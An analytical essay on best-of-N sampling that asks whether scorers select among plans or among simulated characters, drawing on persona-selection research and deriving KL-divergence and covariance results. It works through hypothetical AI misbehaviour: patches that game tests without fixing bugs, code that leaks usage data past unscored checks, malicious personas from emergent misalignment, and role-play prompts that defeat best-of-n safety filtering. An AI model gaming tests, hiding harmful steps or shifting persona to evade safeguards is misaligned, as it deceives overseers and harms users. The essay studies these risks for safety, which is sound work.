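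Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and had random errors for the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' level. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

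Abreu and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways a model can outdo its sources. It can draw on a lawyer for questions of law and a cryptographer for questions of cryptography, which fits the character view well because the model is picking the right author for the topic. Or it can combine what the two know to answer a question neither could answer alone, in which case the answer has no single source.

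A defender of the character view can reply that the chess model simulates a player rated 1500 who never existed. But there is a new vote at every move, and different players may decide it each time, so it isn't obvious that the moves belong to one imaginary person. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model combines authors with different goals, since every player in the data was presumably trying to win. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the method removes errors, and say that it gives no evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

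Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improve on ordinary sampling from base models without using a reward. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescale, whereas a low temperature sharpens the choice of one token at a time. For example, a solution might have two possible openings. Opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single ending. Opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to three equally likely endings, so each of its complete solutions has probability 0.2. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B is chosen 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A is chosen 57% of the time. Sharpening over complete solutions therefore favours an opening with one likely ending over an opening with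 several unlikely ones.

Nobody can list every possible text, so the program starts with a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects the new version mainly according to how probable it is under the model. Karan and Du used α = 4. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling, and 74.8% with their method. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the same model's score to 78.5%. Their method uses almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

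Karan and Du's result shows that we can get much better plans out of a model without telling it what sort of author to imitate and without any scorer except its own probabilities. The gains are over the same model's ordinary output. Karan and Du didn't compare the model with the people who wrote its training data, so unlike the chess result, theirs doesn't show that a model can outdo those people. It also doesn't show that their method finds solutions ordinary sampling can't, because ordinary sampling solves just as many problems when given enough attempts at each.

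Training can also make most of such a gain permanent. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), using sixteen candidates added 12.4 points to a model's score. After the researchers trained the model to imitate the sharpened distribution, it gained 11.6 of those points with a single answer, and running the sampler as well added only 1.6 more. This suggests that the sampler's gain came mostly from something the model could learn to do reliably, not from flukes.

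### Lucky attempts

Flukes matter when a scorer judges by results, because they make a success weaker evidence about its author. Suppose a bug appears at random in half of all runs, so a useless patch passes a single run of the test half the time. Half of the simulated programmers are careful and write a working repair 20% of the time. The others are careless and do so 5% of the time. A careful programmer's patch then passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a careless one's with 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. If we keep a patch that passed, the probability that its author is careful rises only from 50% to 53%.

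If we run the test ten times and keep only a patch that passes every run, useless patches almost never survive. The probability that the author is careful rises to 80%, though one chosen patch in five still comes from a careless programmer who happened to get it right. So noise in the scores supports the plan view only because a noisy scorer hardly selects for good patches, and therefore hardly selects for character. A better scorer selects more strongly for both whenever better characters write better patches.

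When luck affects results, selecting the best result can also favour authors who take risks. Suppose that a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. If we train a model on records of these actions and then ask it to complete a record that ends with 10, it will choose the gamble, because every such record contains it. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, half of what the safe action earns. Likewise, if we let 16 simulated traders trade for a month and keep the one who made the most, we will tend to keep a trader who takes large risks. The high return is little evidence of skill, but it is some evidence of the trader's attitude to risk. If we copy the trader's strategy next month, we will take the same risks with no reason to expect the same luck.

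### Steps that the scorer never saw

The main objection to the plan view is that a plan can contain steps that serve its author and don't affect its score. Suppose the winning patch fixes the bug and passes every test, but also sends the project's usage data to an outside address. We chose the patch for what the tests measured, but when we install it, we also install the code that sends the data. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar worry about what they call unfaithful actors. An actor playing Hamlet could have the prince argue for higher pay for actors, and the audience would still see most of the play.

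A defender of the plan view can reply that selection doesn't make such steps more common unless plans containing them tend to score higher. If one patch in a thousand leaks data, and leaky patches pass the tests as often as others, one chosen patch in a thousand will leak data, the same rate as drawing a single sample. We can also have the scorer check for outside connections.

This reply is correct if the score is unrelated to whatever else the author does, but the character view denies that. If programmers who plant such code are three times as likely to pass the tests, perhaps because they are more skilled, then about three chosen patches in a thousand will leak data. Whether traits that nobody scored do shift in this way is an empirical question. Adding checks helps only with the steps that somebody thought of in advance.

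A better reply is that unwanted steps can appear even if no simulated character wants them. A large N favours answers that a learned scorer overrates, and Faria and Smith found that quality could fall as N grew. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, a large enough sample will contain a long, bad answer from a character who was long-winded but not cheating. The remedy is then a better scorer or a smaller N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions on the model and the reward model, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by one common measure, how often its answers win in pairwise comparisons.

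The reply works best when the output is complete at the time of scoring. What a finished patch does depends only on its code, not on who wrote it. But Veedrac's paperclip program goes back to the model for new ideas and code every time it runs. We might choose it for its high paperclip forecast, but that would settle very little about what it will do, which depends on the characters who answer those later requests. A coding agent that we choose for its first hour of work and then leave running has the same problem.

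The two views also predict different patterns of unwanted steps. If the scorer chooses only among plans, the unwanted steps in winning patches should either help the score or appear about as often as in any other patch. If it chooses among characters, unwanted steps should occur together, as one person's habits do. For example, patches that return the expected test values without fixing the bug should contain misleading comments more often than other patches, even though comments don't affect the test results.

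## The view that a trained assistant's samples all come from one character

On the single-character view, the Assistant writes nearly every sample from a post-trained model, so the scorer chooses among one agent's proposals, like an editor who asks a staff writer for 16 headlines and prints one. A habit such as writing misleading comments could then turn up in any of the 16 patches, and choosing the best patch would do little to avoid it. If 16 different simulated programmers had written the patches, the habit should turn up in only some of them.

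On this view, the candidates share the Assistant's dispositions and all want the same things, so they are neither neutral plans nor rival agents. A saboteur who gave higher scores to patches with security holes would mostly find holes that the Assistant had left by mistake. Choosing among candidates would also do little to remove a fault in the Assistant, since every candidate would tend to have it.

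### Training as evidence about one character

The best-developed reason to expect this comes from the persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. The argument has three steps.

1. Pre-training teaches a model a distribution over characters. This includes many hypotheses about the Assistant in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example pairs a prompt with a reply and serves as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the reply become more probable, and hypotheses that predicted something else become less probable.
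3. The result is a new distribution over versions of the Assistant, which largely determines how the finished product behaves.

For example, suppose a base model gives equal odds to a patient Assistant, who replies politely 90% of the time, and an irritable one, who does so 60% of the time. Each polite training example multiplies the odds in favour of the patient Assistant by 1.5, so ten examples raise them to about 58 to 1. Even then, 16 samples would all come from the patient Assistant only about three quarters of the time. Real post-training uses far more examples, though Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates probabilities in this way.

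The theory is a weaker claim than the single-character view. Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim that there is a single, coherent Assistant that stays the same across contexts. Post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and the conversation so far both still affect which version a given run simulates. The single-character view includes the further claim that, for any one prompt, those versions are nearly the same.

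Marks and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model already has flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and that developers then train it almost entirely on dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful person might. Adapting that machinery is probably simpler than learning to pursue goals from scratch, which would explain why training settles on a character.

They are confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but they are unsure whether it is complete, since post-training might also give a model goals that belong to no character. Training can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character behind it, as it did in networks that learned chess by reinforcement learning without any human games to imitate. They are also unsure whether the theory will stay accurate as post-training grows. Post-training grew substantially during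 2025, and they had no impression that the theory was predicting behaviour less well, but they find it plausible that this will change.

These doubts weaken the single-character view less than they may seem to. If a model had a goal of its own, separate from any character, all its samples would presumably reflect that goal. The scorer would still be choosing among one agent's proposals, but that agent wouldn't be the Assistant. A router that switches between characters would be a bigger problem.

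### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the model's internal activity over its answers for each role and found the main directions in which these averages differed.

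The direction that explained the most variation ran from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. When the models answered as themselves, their activity lay only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. Along the next nine directions, it lay much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant axis" as the difference between this default activity and the average activity across the roles.

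Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end and had them continue "My job is to", the models wrote more about supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less about religious callings.

In one of their examples, they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, and it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they artificially pushed its activity away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. So when an assistant generates 16 patches for a bug, the Assistant character probably writes all of them, rather than a different character like Alex Carter writing each one.

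Lu and colleagues also followed simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, accounting for 53 to 77% of the variance. All N samples in best-of-N answer the same message, so they share this predictor. The remaining 23 to 47% includes the effects of the rest of the conversation and whatever the researchers' summary of the message missed, as well as chance.

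That is only indirect evidence about sampling. The study compares averages for different prompts, and averages don't show how much 16 replies to one prompt vary. Lu and colleagues themselves conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region.

### The coin that favours the Assistant

If the Assistant's preferences affected only its own replies, a post-trained model could still be neutral when writing as somebody else. Marks and colleagues tested this by writing a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it.

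The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with every pairing of five tasks that Claude likes and five that it dislikes, and with heads and tails swapped, for 50 versions in total. The post-trained model consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

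The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what Claude prefers, and the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters that the model writes.

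On any of these explanations, the post-trained model's samples already favor some answers before a scorer chooses among them. Suppose a scorer accepts only "tails". With the base model, 16 samples would almost certainly include one. With the post-trained model, they would include one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and finding one would take 100 samples on average. Selection can still produce "tails", but it has to overcome the preference already in the samples.

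The effect has limits. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. The coin-flip tasks were also extreme cases of what Claude likes and dislikes, so two reasonable ways of fixing a bug might not differ enough in appeal for the bias to show.

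### How much advice varies

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured how much an assistant's replies differ. They sorted advice into five "personas". The Healer and the Enabler comfort, the Stoic and the Doomer challenge, and the Technician gives neutral, practical instructions. Unlike the Enabler and the Doomer, the Healer and the Stoic help the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision.

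In the study, "persona" means the stance of a single reply, not an identity with goals. A doctor who comforts one patient and challenges the next is still the same doctor. So we can't infer how many characters a model's replies come from by checking whether it always reassures people or takes all five stances. The study can still show whether an assistant has a disposition that its samples share.

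They first compared replies to 1,280 personal situations posted on Reddit. Healer replies made up 46.2% of the top-rated human replies and between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from each of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled the replies, and the shares depend heavily on the labeller. With Gemma-4-31B-it, they were 13.8% for people and 55.4% to 78.8% for the three models. With all three labellers, the models reassured much more than people did.

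The researchers could see when this tendency appears in the open model OLMo-3-7B, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. On a larger set of 1,652 situations, the share of Healer replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after training on example replies, 78.2% after training on preferences between replies, and 74.0% in the final model. Reassurance increased in all three labellers' labels, but the overall variety of stances fell only in GPT-5.4-nano's.

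These comparisons concern variety across situations, but a scorer can only use variety across samples. An assistant could challenge everyone in denial and comfort everyone grieving. Its stance would then vary a great deal between situations, but 16 replies to one person would all take the same stance.

Kumar and colleagues drew six replies per situation from the final OLMo model and checked whether at least one took the same stance as the human reply, or the constructive version of that stance (Stoic in place of Doomer, Healer in place of Enabler). At least one reply matched in 97.2% of situations where the target was support, 33.7% where it was practical help, and 7.9% where it was challenge. A scorer looking for a constructive challenge would therefore usually have found none among the six replies.

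Drawing more samples would help slowly. If every situation were equally likely to produce a constructive challenge, finding one in 7.9% of situations with six samples would mean that about 1.4% of replies contain one. Sixteen samples would then include a constructive challenge in about 20% of situations. The figure would be lower if some situations are much less likely than others to produce one, which seems realistic.

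Changing the prompt did more. On 77 matched situations, telling the model what stance the human reply had taken, or giving it a rationale reconstructed from that reply, roughly tripled the share of challenge targets matched in six samples, to 21.7% and 23.1% respectively. The model's internal state also seems to reflect the need for a challenge more often than its replies do. A simple classifier applied to the network's state just before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a Stoic reply, but only 5% of the replies in those situations were Stoic. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it fits the idea of one character who notices that someone needs a challenge and offers comfort anyway.

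Kumar and colleagues also tested best-of-N with up to 64 candidates. For each of 256 situations, Gemma picked the best of the OLMo model's replies, and a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, rated the same picks. With 64 candidates, the improvement in how close the stance was to the human reply's was only 28% as large by Qwen's ratings as by Gemma's, and the improvement in quality was 56% as large. The gap between the judges widened with more candidates. Some of the apparent selection for stance was therefore probably selection for replies that Gemma overrated. This problem would be worse if the candidates differed little in stance, because Gemma's errors would then have more influence on the choice. However, stance may also simply be harder than quality for the two judges to rate.

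Training can restore the variety, but variety alone has little value. When the researchers trained the OLMo model to imitate human replies, it used the five stances about as evenly as people do. But when the human had replied as a Stoic, 57 to 68% of the model's replies were Doomer replies. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

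Of the 13 training methods compared, the best first taught the model to imitate its own replies whose stance was closest to the human one, then rewarded it for quality. In a second study, 159 raters ranked this model above the original for expected long-term help 56.3% of the time. They also saw more potential for harm in its replies. So developers can widen an assistant's range of stances without replacing the assistant, which is another reason not to count stances as characters.

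### Many answers with the same idea

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers reportedly fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

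Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and no other comparison appeared in more than 18.4%. Some answers gave several metaphors, which made the pool look more varied. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it was an unusually favourable example for showing that answers are alike.

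Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original study measured similarity. It scored pairs of answers by how close they were in meaning, treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. The unrelated answers naturally scored much lower. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32% of those scored above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Without a matching set of human answers, nobody can say whether that much sameness is unusual.

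Rare ideas matter most for best-of-N. If a single model had the same mix as the 617 committed answers, 16 samples would include something other than a river about 92% of the time, so a scorer that ranked rivers lowest would usually select a different answer. But that mix pools 15 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether each model has the same rare ideas. One model's answers could be much more uniform.

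On the single-character view, samples can vary widely in their plans but not much in their apparent goals. Any competent poet can compare time to a river and then to a glacier, so even a varied pool of metaphors could have a single author. Likewise, sixteen patches might fix a bug in five different ways and all be the work of one conscientious Assistant.

### When the samples stop sharing a character

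Sampling at a high temperature can produce characters other than the Assistant. Suppose that, at the first token, the model gives 99% probability to an opening typical of the Assistant and 1% to an opening typical of another character. At a temperature of 2, the second opening's probability rises to about 9%. But the higher temperature also makes every later token more erratic, so some of the added variety will be garbled text that doesn't express any coherent character.

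Role-play prompts move the model much further. Without such a prompt, the three models that Lu and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. When prompts told them to play characters willing to answer, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. The kind of character matters as well as its distance from the Assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but demons gave more harmful answers.

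Long conversations can have a similar effect without anyone asking for a role, as the drift in therapy-like conversations showed. A user can also fill a prompt with examples in which the Assistant agrees to everything. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as giving the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with harmful requests. Developers can counteract some of these shifts. Lu and colleagues kept the models' activity from falling below its typical level on the Assistant axis, which cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting the models' abilities.

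But all N samples share the role-play prompt or the long conversation, just as they would share the writer's label in the arithmetic experiment. The scorer can choose between characters only if the model could continue that context as more than one of them, such as a demon or the Assistant.

Occasionally a model's reply isn't in the Assistant's voice at all. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently because the conversation resembled part of a script. A scorer that compared such a reply with an ordinary one would be choosing between the Assistant and text that isn't the Assistant's.

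The exception that matters most for bug fixes is a model that behaves well in some samples and badly in others under the same prompt. Training on a narrow kind of bad output can produce such a model, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, training on wrong medical answers makes a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more probable, but it needn't eliminate the helpful one. If 10% of a model's samples came from a malicious Assistant, a pool of 16 would include at least one such sample about 81% of the time. Using a test suite to select from that pool would mean choosing between a helpful Assistant and a malicious one, even though the tests check only whether the code works.

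## Calculating how much of the choice falls on the character

As with the patches that leak data, selection makes a malicious Assistant's work more common only if that work tends to score higher. To calculate how much more common, we need each character's share of the samples and the scores its work tends to get.

### Writing the model as a mixture

Let y be a complete output and c a character. We can write the model's sampling distribution as

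p(y) = Σ p(c) · p(y | c),

where p(c) is the share of samples that character c writes, p(y | c) is the probability that c writes y, and the sum runs over all the characters. This is a simpler relative of Andreas's formula, with a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions bundled into c.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this form and suggest that each component could correspond to one source of the training data. They then combine the components into two, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, let the weights depend on the prompt. Best-of-N requires prompt-dependent weights because all N samples share a prompt, so p(c) below means a character's share for that prompt.

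Any distribution can be split into components, so the main assumption is that the components are characters. Wolf and colleagues describe their mixture as "one analyzable choice" for modelling a set of agents or personas. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model, and in their experiments they used fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 as stand-ins for them.

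### How far selection moves the samples

Suppose first that the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Let F(r) be the probability that a random sample scores r or less. Best-of-N returns y when one of the N samples is y and the other N − 1 all score lower, so the distribution of chosen outputs is

q(y) = N · F(r(y))^(N−1) · p(y).

With N = 16, an output that beats 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely as before. The best outputs become almost 16 times as likely, and a median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

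The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a scorer kept exactly the better half of all outputs, each kept output would become twice as likely, and the KL divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats.

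For best-of-N with a continuous score, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This follows from the formula for q, because F(r(y)) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among ordinary samples, so its logarithm averages −1/N for the best of N. The divergence is 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 5.93 nats for 1,024, for any model and scorer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples we draw, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The KL divergence is also limited when we select patches with a test suite. If 23% of patches pass, then once nearly every pool contains a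 passing patch, further samples change almost nothing, and the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/0.23), or 1.47 nats.

Best-of-N only roughly approximates the reward-weighted distribution that Faria and Smith wrote down, but it is very close to a variant of it. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. The win rate is how often a chosen output scores at least as well as a fresh sample. Their distribution multiplies p(y) by exp(k · F(r(y))), where the constant k sets how strong the selection is. Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1), or 94% for 16 samples. This is always within one percentage point of the optimum at the same KL divergence, and the gap is widest at N = 2.

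The exponent uses the output's rank, F(r(y)), rather than its raw score, so a patch that scores far above the runner-up gets no more weight than one that scores slightly above it.

### Dividing the selection between character and plan

The split between character and plan follows directly from the fact that the scorer's only input is the text. If two characters write the same patch, the scorer treats the two copies alike. So selection changes which texts we get, but the probability that a given text y came from a given character c is the same after selection as before it, q(c | y) = p(c | y).

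The chain rule for KL divergence gives two ways to calculate the divergence for pairs of a character and a text.

1. Take the text first and then the character. The text contributes KL(q(y) ‖ p(y)). The character adds nothing, because its probability given the text hasn't changed.
2. Take the character first and then the text. The character contributes the divergence between the new and old shares of characters. The text adds the average divergence within each character's own output.

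The two totals must be equal, so

KL(q(y) ‖ p(y)) = KL(q(c) ‖ p(c)) + Σ q(c) · KL(q(y | c) ‖ p(y | c)).

The first term on the right is the part of the selection that falls on the character, and the second is the part that falls on the plan. If the scorer has other information about the author, such as which of several prompts produced the patch, the equation no longer holds.

The rival views of best-of-N correspond to different sizes of these terms. If the Assistant writes everything, the character term is zero, because there is no other character to choose. It is also zero if many characters with different aims all score equally well. The plan term is zero if each character always gets the same score whatever it writes, since the score then depends only on which character wrote the text. Most real cases should fall in between.

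### A careful coder and a test-gamer

Suppose a careful coder writes 95% of a model's patches and passes the tests 20% of the time. A test-gamer, whose code returns the expected values without fixing the bug, writes the other 5% and passes 80% of the time. Out of every 100 patches, 19 careful ones and 4 gamed ones pass, so the test-gamer wrote 4 of the 23 passing patches, or 17.4%.

Keeping only the patches that pass makes each of them 1/0.23 times as likely, which amounts to the 1.47 nats calculated above. The part that falls on the character is

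0.174 · log(0.174/0.05) + 0.826 · log(0.826/0.95) = 0.10 nats.

The other 1.37 nats fall on the plan. By this measure, about 93% of the selection went into finding a patch that passes and 7% into changing which character wrote it, even though the test-gamer's share more than tripled.

The 17.4% and the 0.10 nats are both right. KL divergence averages over all the patches we might get, and most of those still come from the careful coder, whose share has changed little. For someone about to install one patch, the 17.4% matters much more. Gui and colleagues point out more generally that two ways of selecting can have the same KL divergence and behave very differently. In their experiments, the length of replies varied a lot, but the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this.

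The test-gamer's share is almost the same with a pool of 16. About 98.5% of such pools contain a passing patch. If the scorer picks at random from the passing patches, or from all 16 when none pass, the test-gamer gets 17.1% of the picks.

A quick way to calculate this is to multiply the odds. The test-gamer starts at odds of 1 to 19 and passes four times as often, so the new odds are 4 to 19. If better tests cut the test-gamer's pass rate to 20%, selection would leave the shares unchanged. If they cut it to 5%, selection would reduce the test-gamer's share from 5% of all patches to 1.3% of those that pass.

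### A rare character with occasional top scores

A rare character that matters little in a small pool can matter a great deal in a large one. Suppose a rare character writes 1% of the samples and gets a top score on 1 in 100 of them, while a common character writes the other 99% and gets a top score on 1 in 10,000. If no sample has a top score, the scorer picks one at random.

| Samples drawn | Chance that some sample has a top score | Chance that the rare character wrote the chosen sample |
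|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 86.3% | 43.5% |

At 16 samples, the scorer picks the rare character about 1.1% of the time, barely more than with no selection. At 10,000 samples, it does so about 44% of the time. Beyond that, the figure levels off at just over 50%, because the rare character produces about half of all top scores. This fits the worry in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that more samples reach stranger authors. In this example, the rare character begins to matter when N approaches 5,000, the average number of samples it takes to find one top score.

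An engineer who checked the output of best-of-16 would almost certainly miss the problem. Distinguishing 1.1% from 1.0% would take well over 50,000 selected outputs, and even then the engineer could predict little about what happens at 10,000 samples without also knowing how often each character gets a top score.

The character's share of the total KL divergence also grows with the number of samples. It rises from about 2% of a very small total at 16 samples to 19% at 10,000 samples (1.33 of 6.96 nats).

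### Why selection can multiply a share by at most N

Best-of-N can return a character's work only if that character wrote at least one of the N samples. Each sample has probability p(c) of coming from character c, so the probability that at least one does is at most N · p(c). Selection therefore multiplies any character's share by at most N, whatever the scorer rewards. The exact ceiling is slightly lower, at 1 − (1 − p(c))^N. For a character with a 1% share and 16 samples, it is 14.9%.

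The limit also holds for every individual text, since F in the formula for q is never more than 1. Sriraman and Block use it to bound the damage from a flawed reward model. The reward model ranks pairs wrongly at most N times as often on the outputs that best-of-N selects as on ordinary samples.

This guarantee is more reassuring the rarer the character is. With 16 samples, a character who writes one sample in a million can account for at most 16 chosen outputs in a million. But the test-gamer writes 5% of samples, so its exact ceiling is 56% of chosen outputs. The guarantee is nearly useless in that case, and we have to look at how often each character passes.

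Prompts have no such limit. For the trait "agreeableness" in Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated that each sentence of a suitably written prompt moves the odds towards the badly behaved component by about 20 nats, a factor of almost 500 million. Best-of-16 can move a character's share by at most log 16, or 2.8 nats. Wolf and colleagues also consider a defender who draws n samples and keeps the best-behaved one. They prove that an attacker can overcome this defence by lengthening the prompt by log n divided by the nats per sentence. For 16 samples and 20 nats per sentence, that is about a seventh of a sentence. The 20-nat estimate comes from a fine-tuned stand-in for the badly behaved component, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the gap between the effects of prompting and best-of-16 is very large.

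A similar limit applies to outputs we do want, since a scorer can't select what the model never writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves more generally that coverage limits what any method can achieve by sampling and scoring. Coverage here means, roughly, how much probability the base model already gives to the outputs that a better policy would produce.

### The same limit in quantilizers

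Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, have the same guarantee. As MIRI explains, Taylor showed that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. This is because picking from the top 10% makes no action more than 10 times as likely, so it can't multiply any expected cost by more than 10, even for a cost nobody thought to measure.

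The limit on characters is the special case in which the cost is 1 if a particular character wrote the output and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then that character's share of the outputs.

Picking at random from the top 1/N has the same cap as best-of-N and gets the highest expected score of any method with that cap. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-N a simpler method that is almost as good. By rank, a random choice from the top sixteenth beats 96.9% of ordinary samples on average, compared with 94% for best-of-16. But best-of-16 has a smaller KL divergence, 1.84 nats compared with 2.77.

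The guarantee limits only harm, and it assumes that the harm is tolerable under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* illustrates this assumption with a teacher who may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't forget those that occur often in the teacher's own demonstrations. The assumption can fail when the unscored effects of ordinary actions are sometimes very good and sometimes very bad. The base distribution might then be acceptable only because the benefits offset the harm, and selection could increase the harm without increasing the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation, drawing one sample and keeping it, retains a guarantee.

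Repeated choices weaken the limit further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that two patches are harmless separately but open a security hole together, and that each appears in 1% of the samples for its own bug. With one sample per bug, we would install both about once in 10,000 times. If we run best-of-16 for each bug and the scorer favours both patches, we could install both about 2.2% of the time. That is more than 200 times as often, even though each selection makes its own patch at most 16 times as likely.

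### What happens to a trait that nobody scored

We can also calculate what selection does to an unscored trait, such as misleading comments when the tests check only the code. The simplest case is Faria and Smith's reward-weighted distribution, written with λ in place of 1/β:

q_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z(λ).

λ sets how strongly the score counts, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Much alignment training aims for a high reward with a penalty for KL divergence, and Beirami and colleagues point out that a distribution of this form solves that problem. So the result below also applies to that kind of training, in the ideal case.

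Let t(y) measure the unscored trait. Its average under q_λ is E[t · exp(λr)] / E[exp(λr)], where E means an average over the model's ordinary samples. Differentiating with respect to λ and setting λ = 0 gives

E[t · r] − E[t] · E[r] = Cov(t, r).

Under light selection for score, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with the score. If misleading comments tend to occur with good scores in ordinary samples, light selection makes them more common. If the two are uncorrelated, misleading comments don't become more common at first.

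In the example of the coder and the test-gamer, let r be 1 for a patch that passes and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the test-gamer wrote it and 0 otherwise. The covariance of r and t is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0285. At λ = 0.1, the test-gamer's share should rise from 5% by about 0.285 percentage points, and the full formula gives 0.293.

In best-of-N sampling with a continuous score r, the average of t changes by exactly the covariance of t with the weight N · F(r)^(N−1), where F(r) is the fraction of samples that score below r. This holds for any N. When N is large, the weight is close to zero for all but the top samples, so the covariance of t with the score across ordinary samples can have the opposite sign from the actual change.

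The safe action and the gamble from the discussion of lucky attempts are a good test of this. A steady character writes 90% of the samples and always earns 1. A gambler writes the other 10%, earning 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The gambler does worse on average, and with two samples its share of the chosen outputs drops from 10% to 1.9%. That share rises to 7.7% with 16 samples and 39% with 100, so a check at N = 2 alone would wrongly suggest that selection also works against the gambler at larger N.

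Covariance can also be divided between character and plan. It equals the average covariance within each character's own samples plus the covariance between the characters' average traits and their average scores. Suppose that half of the test-gamer's patches and 1% of the careful coder's contain misleading comments, and that within each character's patches the comments are unrelated to passing. The average covariance within characters is then zero. Misleading comments appear in 3.5% of all patches but 9.5% of those that pass, only because the test-gamer wrote a larger share of the passing patches than of all patches.

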